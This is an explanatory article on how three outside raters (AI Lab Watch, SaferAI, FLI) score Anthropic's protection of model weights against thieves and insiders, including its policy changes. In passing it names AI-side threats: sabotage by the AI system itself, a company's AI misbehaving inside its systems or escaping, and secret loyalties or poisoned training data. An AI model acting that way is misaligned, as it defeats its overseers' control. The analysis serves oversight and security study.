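# Outside ratings of Anthropic's security by AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute

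## What weight security and insider threat mean, and what Anthropic has promised

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Since 2024, three outside groups have graded it and its rivals, partly on how well they protect their models from thieves and their own staff. AI Lab Watch is a website where the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman scores AI companies on what they do to avert extreme risks. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' risk management, mostly from the policies they publish. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, issues the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts gives each company letter grades. Anthropic usually ranks first overall but often doesn't on security, partly because of what each group chose to grade and partly because of what Anthropic has put in writing.

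### Weights and the people who might steal them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that people who use Claude through Anthropic's own service have to get past filters and monitoring, while a thief who runs the weights on other machines faces neither. The thief can use the model for as long as they want, and the company cannot recall the copy. Anthropic is mainly worried here about help with biological and similar weapons. That help would take many exchanges over a long period, so unlimited access would be especially useful to someone seeking it.

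Weight security is the measures that stop people from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic sorts the attacks into six routes: employees' laptops and phones, outside software and suppliers, office break-ins and coercion of staff, cloud servers, turning limited access into fuller access, and moving the data out of the company's systems. Insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or tampers with the weights. It is hard to defend against because so much of security is designed to keep strangers out. Outside attackers can also work through insiders, as when a spy agency bribes or blackmails an employee.

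*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, provides the usual scale for weight security. It ranks security by the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

| RAND level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations, in their routine operations |
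| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, in their top-priority operations |

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are easy to confuse with RAND's SL scale. Each ASL is a package of safeguards that Anthropic ties to how dangerous a model's abilities are, and it covers misuse by customers as well as theft. Levels with the same number are not equivalent. For example, RAND counts insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, while Anthropic leaves many of them out of ASL-3. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund treat SL4 as another name for Anthropic's old ASL-4 security standard. Anthropic described that standard only as protection against theft by state-level adversaries and never spelled out its contents, so the match is a guess, though a reasonable one.

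### What a security grade can measure

A rater could grade a company's security in practice, meaning the controls it runs today. A rater could also grade the company's written commitments about which attackers it will withstand, by when, and what it will do if it fails. A third option is to grade preparation for stronger attackers, meaning the work the company does now on protection it will need once state agencies badly want its models.

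Two invented firms, Alder and Birch, show how security practice can differ from published commitments. Alder keeps its weights on an isolated network, requires two people to approve every access, and pays skilled hackers to attack it each month, but its published policy is a single page that mentions "strong security". Birch has published sixty pages with named attackers, capability thresholds, audits and a promise to stop training if its security falls short, yet its engineers pass copies of the weights around on a shared drive. Alder would rate far higher on practice and Birch on commitments, and both ratings would be correct. We can't judge either firm's preparation from these facts. Alder may have no plan for anyone more capable than a criminal gang, and Birch may be spending heavily on hardware that will hold off a state in three years.

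Outsiders mostly see documents, so Birch can more easily get a good rating from anyone who works from public evidence. Alder has a good reason for its silence, since a detailed account of its defences would help an attacker. But Birch's sixty pages are still useful, because its staff and critics can point to the promise it is breaking. If Alder dismissed half its security team, outsiders would have no published commitment to hold it to.

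### The ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic's commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). This is its safety framework, a published policy on how it finds, judges and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic (2023) presented version 1.0, dated 19 September 2023, as a public commitment that would change over time. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

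Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, replaced lists of specific safeguards with general standards. Anthropic wanted room to adapt its safeguards as it learned more, according to the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 2.0 also clarified which attackers the ASL-3 Security Standard covers. Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic posted a list of planned controls, which it called non-binding. They included a structured insider threat programme, staff clearance levels, and fake model weights as bait for intruders.

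Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) states the standard most fully. The standard applies once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or can fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company must then be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers are activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that attack widely without targeting Anthropic specifically. The standard excludes state programmes that do target Anthropic and roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic's reason is that a model at this level would add little to the harm such actors can already do.

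The version 2 policies also committed Anthropic to deleting the weights and pausing the training of comparable or stronger models if it could not meet the standard or find an equivalent stopgap. However, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed the same threshold without similar protection, provided Anthropic admitted the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

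Anthropic activated the standard in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protection, though it had not established that it did. It reported more than 100 new controls. Anyone who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Company devices block unapproved software. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a low enough limit would make stealing them slower and easier to detect. Anthropic called this control preliminary and listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do. It also had 5.2% of its staff in security and related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% it had said the standard would need.

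### The insider change of 14 May 2025

In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard by rewriting a footnote. Under version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from 31 March, Anthropic promised "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" and put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. It defined basic insider risk as risk from a person without "persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights", and sophisticated insider risk as risk from someone "who has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems.

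Anthropic kept employees on ASL-3's list of attackers, and it still promises to stop those who would first have to break into a system they have no right to use. But every employee falls under one of the two definitions, and those in the excluded group are the best placed to steal. The change for state attackers is smaller than it looks, because version 2.1 already excluded state programmes that target the company through "insider compromise". The new exclusion is for employees with access who act alone, or for a rival or a criminal group.

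Anthropic called this "a minor revision", but SaferAI took points off for it. In the changelog, Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. First, the weapons threat at this level involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thinks they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. The few employees who could steal a model therefore add little to the risk. Second, the danger from automated research is sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal the model.

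The second ground seems sound on its own terms. The first is weaker, because a small number of potential thieves does not by itself mean a small harm. One employee who posts the weights online gives everyone an unguarded model. The argument works only if such a leak is very unlikely, and the changelog offers no evidence that it is. Anthropic's practice is also better here than its promise, since the two-person approval rule applies directly to employees with access, even though the company no longer promises to be well protected against them.

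### Version 3 and its revisions

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. So Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund report another motive, which is that a high capability finding triggered very costly measures under the old policy, giving Anthropic an incentive not to make the finding. Anthropic also stopped specifying future ASL tiers because, it said, fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid.

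On theft and insiders the two sets of measures compare as follows.

| When a model can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Help expert teams make novel ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over more uses | Security roughly at RAND SL4 |
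| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour by insiders, human or AI | Security roughly at RAND SL4; controls that hold even against insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive |

The last cell, which is a recommendation, goes much further on insiders than anything in ASL-3. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, takes the new policy to mean that security must now protect against insider threats, but Anthropic has not committed to that much. Its own plan is to watch insiders closely. Under version 2.2, by contrast, dramatic acceleration of AI research would have required "at minimum" the ASL-4 security standard.

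Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections but weakened its commitments on future security and dropped its commitment to pause. They say the loss of the pause commitment concerns them less than it concerns others, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and partly because the footnote had made the commitment conditional. thezvi is harsher: "This is a plan of action, not a set of commitments." Anthropic still promises that if it has a clear lead with a model that can transform research, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises that if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match them. Neither promise covers the case that thezvi considers most likely, in which a close rival has weaker safety measures.

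Anthropic (2026) offered more transparency in place of firm requirements. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are public but not binding, and regular Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on the security of its weights. Under the Roadmap, Anthropic aims to raise security across the board by July 2027, but it thinks automated research could arrive by early 2027.

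Four revisions had followed by July 2026. None changed the recommendations on theft and insiders, but some changed when those recommendations apply. Version 3.3, of 26 May, redefined the threshold for novel weapons to fit the threat better, so that a model now reaches it when it can substitute for scarce human experts. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 reworked the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, more say over outside review of the Risk Reports. Version 3.4, of 8 July, also cut the number of staff who must receive unredacted Risk Reports, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. This cut is also a precaution against insiders, since Anthropic's reason was that some of the material is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

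Version 3.1 had also made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, and in November 2026 the company announced a delay. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), it put off training its newest model by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that it delayed the release instead, and quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as ready to wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The stated aim was better safeguards against unauthorised hacking, which may have little to do with the theft of weights. Still, Anthropic did pause after giving up its promise to do so, and a rater who read only its policy could not have predicted this.

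## How AI Lab Watch scored readiness for the strongest attackers

AI Lab Watch gave companies credit for both actions and promises that the public could see. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, described the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He had hoped it would attract attention, but by the launch on 30 April he no longer expected that and mostly wanted feedback.

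He listed actions that would make a company's AI safer, then looked for public evidence that each company was taking them. He grouped these actions, or criteria, into categories and weighted both by how much each currently matters for safety and how much the available evidence reveals about it. The overall score is the weighted average of the category scores. On the AI Lab Watch site, he called the weights and the scores on particular criteria "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words more than the numbers.

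### Security in the 2024 version

The first scorecard had a security category, and a reader, Dan H, challenged it within two days. He thought Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic because it had much more experience protecting assets. Stein-Perlman agreed, but his scorecard didn't reflect this advantage because he couldn't find objective criteria, based on public information, that captured what Google did well. He asked readers to suggest some. Dan H's one example was that Google used YubiKeys (physical keys that staff need to log in), while other companies did not do so reliably.

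The method also favoured companies that talked to Stein-Perlman. In *Questions for labs* (2024), he reports that he sent questions to several companies and got almost no answers. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic later sent corrections, some of which included information that was not yet public, and Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48. No other company had sent him substantive corrections by then.

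Stein-Perlman later replaced the scorecard with one written from scratch, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he said he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. When one reader asked why, in that case, it had so many numbers, he replied that they were informative and much better than nothing. Another reader called it silly to score guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. For security, a score of 3% means that he found public evidence for very little of what he wanted companies to do. It doesn't mean that a company has 3% of the security it needs, or a 97% chance of losing its weights.

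### The July 2025 scores

The new scorecard replaced the security category with one called "Prep for extreme security". To do well, a company must prepare to protect its model weights and code by the time AI massively speeds up research and development. That protection must withstand even top-priority operations by the institutions most capable of hacking, which are the attackers RAND's SL5 is meant to stop. A company could therefore score close to zero even if its current security stops every criminal gang.

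On 13 July 2025, Anthropic scored 3% in this category, Google DeepMind scored 5%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek scored 0%. The table shows the scores of the three leading companies and the points each category added to Anthropic's total.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Points for Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.9 | 29% | 32% |
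| Preventing risks from scheming AI | 21% | 3% | 0.6 | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.5 | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 1.4 | 4% | 5% |
| Prep for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.4 | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 2.8 | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.8 | 26% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | **27%** | | **21%** | **17%** |

Security contributed about 0.4 (0.12 × 3) of Anthropic's 27 points. A perfect security score would have contributed 12 points and raised the total to about 39%. Anthropic ranked first mainly because of risk assessment and safety research, which together supplied more than three quarters of its points.

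DeepMind's lead on security added only a quarter of a point to its overall score. If the other categories kept their relative weights, security would have to make up about 79% of the total for DeepMind to overtake Anthropic. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about Anthropic's security from its first place on AI Lab Watch.

The 12% weight looks low given Stein-Perlman's stated views. He weighted security the same as misuse prevention, but wrote in August 2025 that security was more important and much harder. The second half of his weighting rule probably explains this. It gives less weight to categories whose criteria provide little signal, however much those categories matter, and outsiders can see little of a company's security.

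### Reasons for the low marks

Six weeks after the July table, Stein-Perlman compared the security of four companies in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). All four had just said that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, so their case for safety now depended partly on preventing theft of the weights. He thought SL3 was the right security level for the models of the time, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them.

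| Company | Its current security, with his verdict | Its plan for stronger attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claims to be highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals; adequate if true | ASL-4, meant to stop theft by states, once AI can dramatically accelerate AI progress |
| Google DeepMind | Claims SL2; credible, but too weak for its models | At most SL4, once AI can fully automate AI research at a competitive cost |
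| OpenAI | Gives no substance; he guesses slightly above SL2 | Intends to write a higher standard later |
| xAI | Claims to withstand a motivated non-state thief; very implausible | None |

Stein-Perlman doubted Anthropic's claim because of the insider exclusion it had added in May. If a company is vulnerable to many of its own staff, he argued, it is also vulnerable to many outsiders, because many outsiders can hack a member of staff. This is a good objection to the written standard, in which Anthropic promises to stop criminal groups but excludes the employees whose accounts those groups would try to take over. It applies less to Anthropic's actual defences, because an intruder who controls one engineer's laptop still lacks the engineer's physical key and a colleague's approval. Stein-Perlman also presumed that Anthropic changed the standard because it could not meet the old one. The change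 did come just before the standard took effect, but he offers no other evidence and Anthropic gave different reasons.

He credited Anthropic with being the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights against states in the future, but he found the promise barely better than "trust us" without more of a plan. He read ASL-4 as roughly SL5, whereas Williams and Freund later read it as SL4. That careful readers differed by a whole RAND level supports his complaint, because a company can't show that it is on track to meet a standard it hasn't defined.

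None of this explains why DeepMind scored higher. In the August comparison, Anthropic claims more security than DeepMind and aims to withstand stronger attackers. But DeepMind tied its plans to RAND's published levels, which are easier to check than Anthropic's one-line description of ASL-4, and Stein-Perlman had long thought that Google's security was better. Either could explain the two-percentage-point lead, but so could a slightly different judgment on a single criterion. The lead is too small to show which company was better prepared.

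### The argument about weight theft

Stein-Perlman cares most about models that can greatly accelerate AI research. If a rival steals such a model as soon as it is built, the rival can move as fast as the developer, which can then no longer slow down for safety without risking its lead. Keeping the weights secure gives the developer some time to slow down. He finds a good outcome much easier to imagine with SL5 than without it. Strong security would also help against people who poison training data or train a secret loyalty into a model, and against a company's own AI misbehaving inside its systems.

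He adds that a state that stole the weights might sell them, publish them or store them carelessly, and extremists could then get hold of them. This weakens Anthropic's reason for leaving targeted state attacks out of ASL-3. A stolen model may add little to what the state can do, but it would add more for some of the others who could get a copy.

A former member of Anthropic's security team had reached the same conclusion in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, which describes a time when only a few people were working on the problem. Anthropic's team had since grown from two part-time staff to a few dozen, and the company planned to double it. In 2025, Stein-Perlman still judged that no company was on course to keep out state attackers by the time AI dramatically speeds up AI progress.

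The main obstacle is that a company which tightens its security alone slows down its own research and products, as Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, explains in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. If fewer employees can access the weights, for instance, fewer can contribute to the work. The penalty for weak security is less certain, because the public may never learn of a break-in. Brundage thinks companies could reduce the slowdown by investing in security research together.

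Stein-Perlman accepts much of this. He doesn't think even a safety-focused company should adopt SL5 on its own, partly because less careful rivals would be rushing it. He thinks companies would ideally work toward SL5 as fast as they can. In his view, a company that finds this too expensive should have substantially better security than its rivals and be ready to demonstrate it. It should also say openly that the race has left security in a bad state, and try to coordinate with the others so that no company bears the burden alone.

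He predicted that companies would probably abandon their more costly plans and pointed out that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had all written clauses that allowed them to. Anthropic dropped its ASL-4 commitment six months later.

### What a future standard leaves out

Anthropic scored 3% in July 2025, two months after it activated its ASL-3 controls. One objection to this score is that a test based on future attackers reveals little about security today. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* agrees that AI companies are far from being able to stop states, but argues that the level of security matters even when it falls short of that. A company that moves from SL2 to SL3 shuts out criminal gangs that could otherwise post its weights online.

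This reply is right about what the score measures, but that doesn't make the score unfair. Stein-Perlman never presented the category as a measure of current security, and he thinks almost all the risk comes from more powerful future models. He also estimates that a company would need at least a couple of years to reach SL5, and that going faster would probably be prohibitively expensive. Anthropic now thinks automated research could arrive by early 2027. On those two estimates, the work needed to begin by early 2025, some months before the July table.

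Secrecy is a more serious problem for the score, because AI Lab Watch could credit only what was public. Anthropic's 3% might therefore reflect little preparation or little disclosure. The zeros for five companies are ambiguous in the same way, although OpenAI and xAI had not published a standard for stronger attackers.

The scores are also old. In September 2025 Stein-Perlman announced that he was no longer maintaining the site, though he might return or hand it to someone else. His profile now lists it as past work. The last version has small changes elsewhere, such as Anthropic's rise from 12% to 14% on misuse prevention, but every security score is the same as in July. Nobody has since rescored the companies against newer material such as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), by Lisa Thiergart and five co-authors. The 3% score also predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, its security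 roadmap and its delay of November 2026.

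## How SaferAI scored Anthropic's written security commitments

SaferAI rates written commitments, on which the invented firm Birch does well and Alder does badly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's method and applies it to twelve companies. The method uses 65 criteria taken from risk management in older industries, such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria are grouped into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score.

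| Dimension | What a good framework would contain |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown dangers and work out how they could cause harm |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company accepts, and which capabilities trigger which protections |
| Risk treatment | The protections themselves, with regular checks on models and safeguards |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can challenge the decision, and who audits it |

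SaferAI gives each company a mark from 0 to 100% on each criterion. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the matter, 25% for a partial and sparse treatment, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Vague wording lowers the mark, so "we may consider" earns less than "we will". SaferAI argues that a framework should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger arises, which they can't do if the company leaves its choices open. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it, and they published the quotations and reasoning behind every mark.

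The standard is deliberately higher than anything the industry does now. The median company scored 18%, and a company that copied the best text any rival had written on each criterion would score 54%.

### From 2.2 out of 5 to 34%

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. According to TIME, Anthropic scored highest of six companies, with 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI called "moderate". It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta, Mistral and xAI "very weak". In July 2025 SaferAI switched to percentages. Anthropic came first again with 35%, ahead of OpenAI with 33%, but SaferAI rated no company above "weak".

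The paper, which SaferAI revised in March 2026, gives Anthropic 34%, one point below its earlier score, and OpenAI 33%. Both Anthropic scores are for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the drop came from the raters' judgment and not from a new policy. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI makes the two companies practically tied.

The earlier drop looks much larger. A score of 2.2 out of 5 is 44%, so Anthropic seems to have lost nine percentage points between October 2024 and July 2025. SaferAI attributed the fall partly to the insider change of May 2025, when Anthropic excluded employees with access to the weights from its ASL-3 Security Standard. The paper still lists this among the changes that lowered Anthropic's score. Stelling and colleagues object that Anthropic weakened the standard a week before releasing a model that required it, without justifying the change.

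SaferAI is right that Anthropic weakened the standard, but it describes the change inaccurately. It says Anthropic went from resisting "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to resisting "sophisticated insiders" and "state-compromised insiders". In Anthropic's policy, those phrases name the people it does *not* promise to stop. Anthropic gave two reasons for the change in its changelog, one of them weak. SaferAI's complaint about the timing is stronger, since rewriting a requirement just before having to meet it invites suspicion.

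The insider change can't explain much of a nine-point fall, though. It bears most directly on two criteria: whether the framework sets a clear level of security for each level of capability, and whether it defines the security measures precisely. The paper's weights give these about 0.9% and 2.6% of the total score. Anthropic got 50% on both. If it would have got 75% on both without the change, the change lowered its total score by about 0.9 points (25% of 3.5). Even full marks on both would add less than two points.

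A change of method probably had a bigger effect. The first edition, in October 2024, counted every public document, including research papers and the reports that companies publish with new models, while the later one counts only the safety framework. Semafor nevertheless reported that SaferAI had run "the same analysis" in October 2024. SaferAI narrowed the scope because a framework is a continuing commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. It also wanted to avoid favouring companies that publish a lot, and found that model reports varied too much in detail to compare.

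In a 2022 research paper, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave to find dangers nobody has listed yet. But its framework doesn't mention the practice, so it now scores 0% on identifying unknown risks, which is worth 5% of the total. A score of 50% there would add 2.5 points to the total, nearly three times what the insider change probably took away.

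The new scope may also have helped Meta overtake DeepMind, whose 2024 score was twice Meta's. Meta published its framework in February 2025, and DeepMind could no longer get credit for its research. Stelling and colleagues point out that AI Lab Watch, which does credit research, rated DeepMind far above Meta.

Anthropic's policy had also changed in other ways. The 2024 rating came out shortly before version 2.0, which Henry Papadatos of SaferAI criticised as vaguer and weaker than the previous version. Version 1.0 had described a numerical safety buffer, fuller procedures for escalating a problem, and planning for a pause, all of which would have raised Anthropic's later score. SaferAI was therefore right to say "in part", but the two scores measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much Anthropic's security commitments weakened.

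### The marks for security

SaferAI scores security in two places. It grades containment thresholds under risk analysis. These are the levels of security that a framework requires once a model reaches a given capability. It grades containment measures under risk treatment. This is its term for the information security controls against a model's theft or escape, which are used to meet those thresholds. Amazon, Meta and the Emirati company G42 each do well on one and badly on the other.

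| Company | Overall | Containment measures | Containment thresholds (in words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 40% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 40% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 34% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 49% | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 74% | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 25% |

Anthropic ties with OpenAI for third on measures. Its framework describes the controls for ASL-2, the level below ASL-3, in detail under six headings, from suppliers and offices to staff and daily operations. For ASL-3 it gives only the outcomes the controls should achieve. SaferAI gave Anthropic 50% for precision and 25% for proof, because Anthropic promises to test its controls but doesn't show in advance that they will be good enough. Precision counts for 60% and proof for 40%, which gives the 40% in the table. Anthropic also got 25% for outside verification,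 since it plans independent audits but doesn't make them mandatory. That score doesn't affect the result, because SaferAI uses it only when it is higher than the combined score for the other two.

Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on security and is more precise than any other company's. Amazon names its encryption standards and says it tests critical parts of its systems with formal methods, which are mathematical checks that software does what it should.

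Anthropic published similar detail in its May 2025 report on ASL-3, but SaferAI couldn't count those controls because they aren't in the framework. There is a case for leaving them out, because Anthropic could drop a control described only in a report without breaking its policy. But part of the gap between Amazon's and Anthropic's scores comes from which document each company put its details in, so the scores don't show that Amazon protects its weights nearly twice as well.

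The full results give Anthropic 50% for its containment thresholds, though the paper's discussion implies a score below 50%. The main gap is ASL-4, for which SaferAI found no containment threshold. Anthropic's one-line description of ASL-4 is at least the start of a target. DeepMind got 75% because it ties capabilities to RAND's security levels and gives a reason for each pairing. OpenAI got 10% because it doesn't say what level of security would be enough.

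SaferAI also scores whether companies put these thresholds in measurable terms. DeepMind scored 50% for its use of the RAND scale, Anthropic scored 10%, and all the others scored zero. When the scores for both kinds of threshold are averaged, Anthropic ranks fourth with 30%, behind DeepMind (63%), G42 (45%) and Meta (38%).

A company can earn these marks by setting a clear target, even if the target is too low or the company is unlikely to reach it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good. G42, for example, wrote that at its higher levels even theft by state-sponsored attackers should be "highly unlikely", though Stein-Perlman thought no company was on course to keep such attackers out in time.

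SaferAI discloses that it also helped write G42's framework. A company that takes SaferAI's advice will naturally write what SaferAI looks for, so G42's 90% needn't mean that the raters were biased. But the score is weak evidence that the commitment arose independently or that G42 can keep it. The paper also cautions that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out.

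### Why Anthropic still leads risk treatment

Anthropic has the highest score for risk treatment, 41%, even though Amazon scores 34 points higher on containment measures. Half of the risk treatment score is for the protections a company describes, and half is for how it monitors its models and safeguards.

| Company | Protections | Monitoring | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32% | 51% | 41% |
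| OpenAI | 37% | 39% | 38% |
| Amazon | 38% | 8% | 23% |

Anthropic ranks third on protections and first on monitoring. It scored 100% for how often it tests its models, because it is the only company that ties testing to both fixed intervals and increases in computing power. It also did well on sharing results (90%) and on making its tests as demanding as a real attacker's efforts (75%). These are good practices that help a company notice when it needs stronger security, but they don't themselves prevent theft.

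Security has little influence on the overall ranking. Containment measures make up about 4.4% of the total and containment thresholds 1.7%, together about half the weight that AI Lab Watch gave to preparing for the strongest attackers. Full marks on both would raise Anthropic's score from 34% to about 38%. A few other criteria, such as staff training and outside checks on safeguards, also touch on security but have little effect on the total.

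### Whether Anthropic keeps its security promise

Scoring a framework means assuming that the company does what it wrote. Stelling and colleagues admit that this may overrate companies that make many commitments but keep few of them, and underrate companies that have strong defences but few written commitments. They cite xAI as an example of the first kind, because it released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share its evaluation results.

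In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably not meeting its own ASL-3 Security Standard, in which it promises strong protection against corporate spies. Anthropic runs Claude in data centres that belong to cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, so Claude's weights can be no safer than those companies make them. Habryka thought that a determined team inside one of these companies, with access to the machines, could probably steal the weights.

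Whether this would break the promise depends on who counts as an insider. If only Anthropic's own employees do, then a team at a cloud company is an outside group of corporate spies, which Anthropic has promised to stop. But if the term covers anyone who can get access to the systems that process the weights, the team falls under the exclusion that Anthropic added in May 2025.

The wording of version 2.2 fits the wider meaning better, because Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders by their access to those systems and didn't mention an employer. But the narrower meaning is closer to ordinary usage, and most people who read that Anthropic is protected against corporate spies would assume that includes spies at its suppliers. Under the wider meaning, Anthropic may well be keeping its promise, but the promise covers much less than it seems to.

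Habryka may also be wrong about the facts. Physical access makes theft easier, but Anthropic and its suppliers may have encryption and monitoring that would stop such a team, and they have good reason not to publish the details. His argument raises a serious doubt that the public evidence doesn't settle.

SaferAI's method can't settle this question either, because Anthropic would get the same marks for its text whether or not the cloud companies' staff could steal its weights. Anthropic scored 75% for external audit because it commits to an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic wrote the required reports and held the required meetings without checking whether the weights were safe. Anthropic's protections for employees who speak up, which SaferAI scored at 90%, would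 give staff a better route if they thought the company was breaking the standard. They include anonymous reporting and a ban on agreements that would discourage employees from raising safety concerns in public.

Such ambiguities may eventually cost developers money under California's SB-53, which allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. But Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

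### The missing score for version 3

SaferAI does not appear to have published a score for any of the five versions of the policy that Anthropic has issued since 2.2. Version 3.0 came out after the assessment closed. The paper mentions it mainly as an example of a company explaining a change openly, in contrast to xAI and DeepMind, which had weakened parts of their frameworks without clear reasons. SaferAI also left out Anthropic's December 2025 Frontier Compliance Framework because it considered version 2.2 more comprehensive.

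Version 3 would probably lose marks for dropping the promise to pause. The criterion on halting development makes up about 3.3% of the total, and Anthropic scored 50% on it. A zero would lower Anthropic's total by 1.6 points and put it behind OpenAI if nothing else changed. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, which is a reason to think the old promise was worth less than its mark.

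SaferAI might raise Anthropic's score for security thresholds if it treats the company as it treated DeepMind, even though Anthropic has given up its commitment to meet them. Version 3 recommends RAND SL4, which is far more specific than the old line about ASL-4. DeepMind also words its levels as recommendations and makes them depend on what the rest of the industry does, and SaferAI still gave it 75%.

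## Where security enters the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, does cover version 3 of Anthropic's policy, specifically version 3.2. A panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies and ranked Anthropic first, with a C+. None of the index's six domains is about security, and security has very little effect on the overall grade, although the institute's website says the panel rates companies "on key safety and security domains".

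### How the panel makes a grade

The Institute's staff first gather evidence on 37 indicators, which they sort into the six domains. Most of it comes from companies' own documents, with some from research papers, safety benchmarks and the press. In April 2026 they also sent each company a survey, which Anthropic and four others answered. They put everything into grading sheets and gave these to the panel on 3 June, the cutoff for evidence.

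Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade per domain and decides how much each indicator in the domain counts. Reviewers grade only the domains they know well. The Future of Life Institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averages them to get a score for each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much weight any reviewer gave to security.

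The published letter grades fit a rule in which a company gets the highest letter whose value its score reaches. A B- is worth 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the last two editions, so it lost its C+, which requires 2.3. The table in the 2026 edition gives OpenAI a C, as does Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), although one passage in the Institute's text still has C+.

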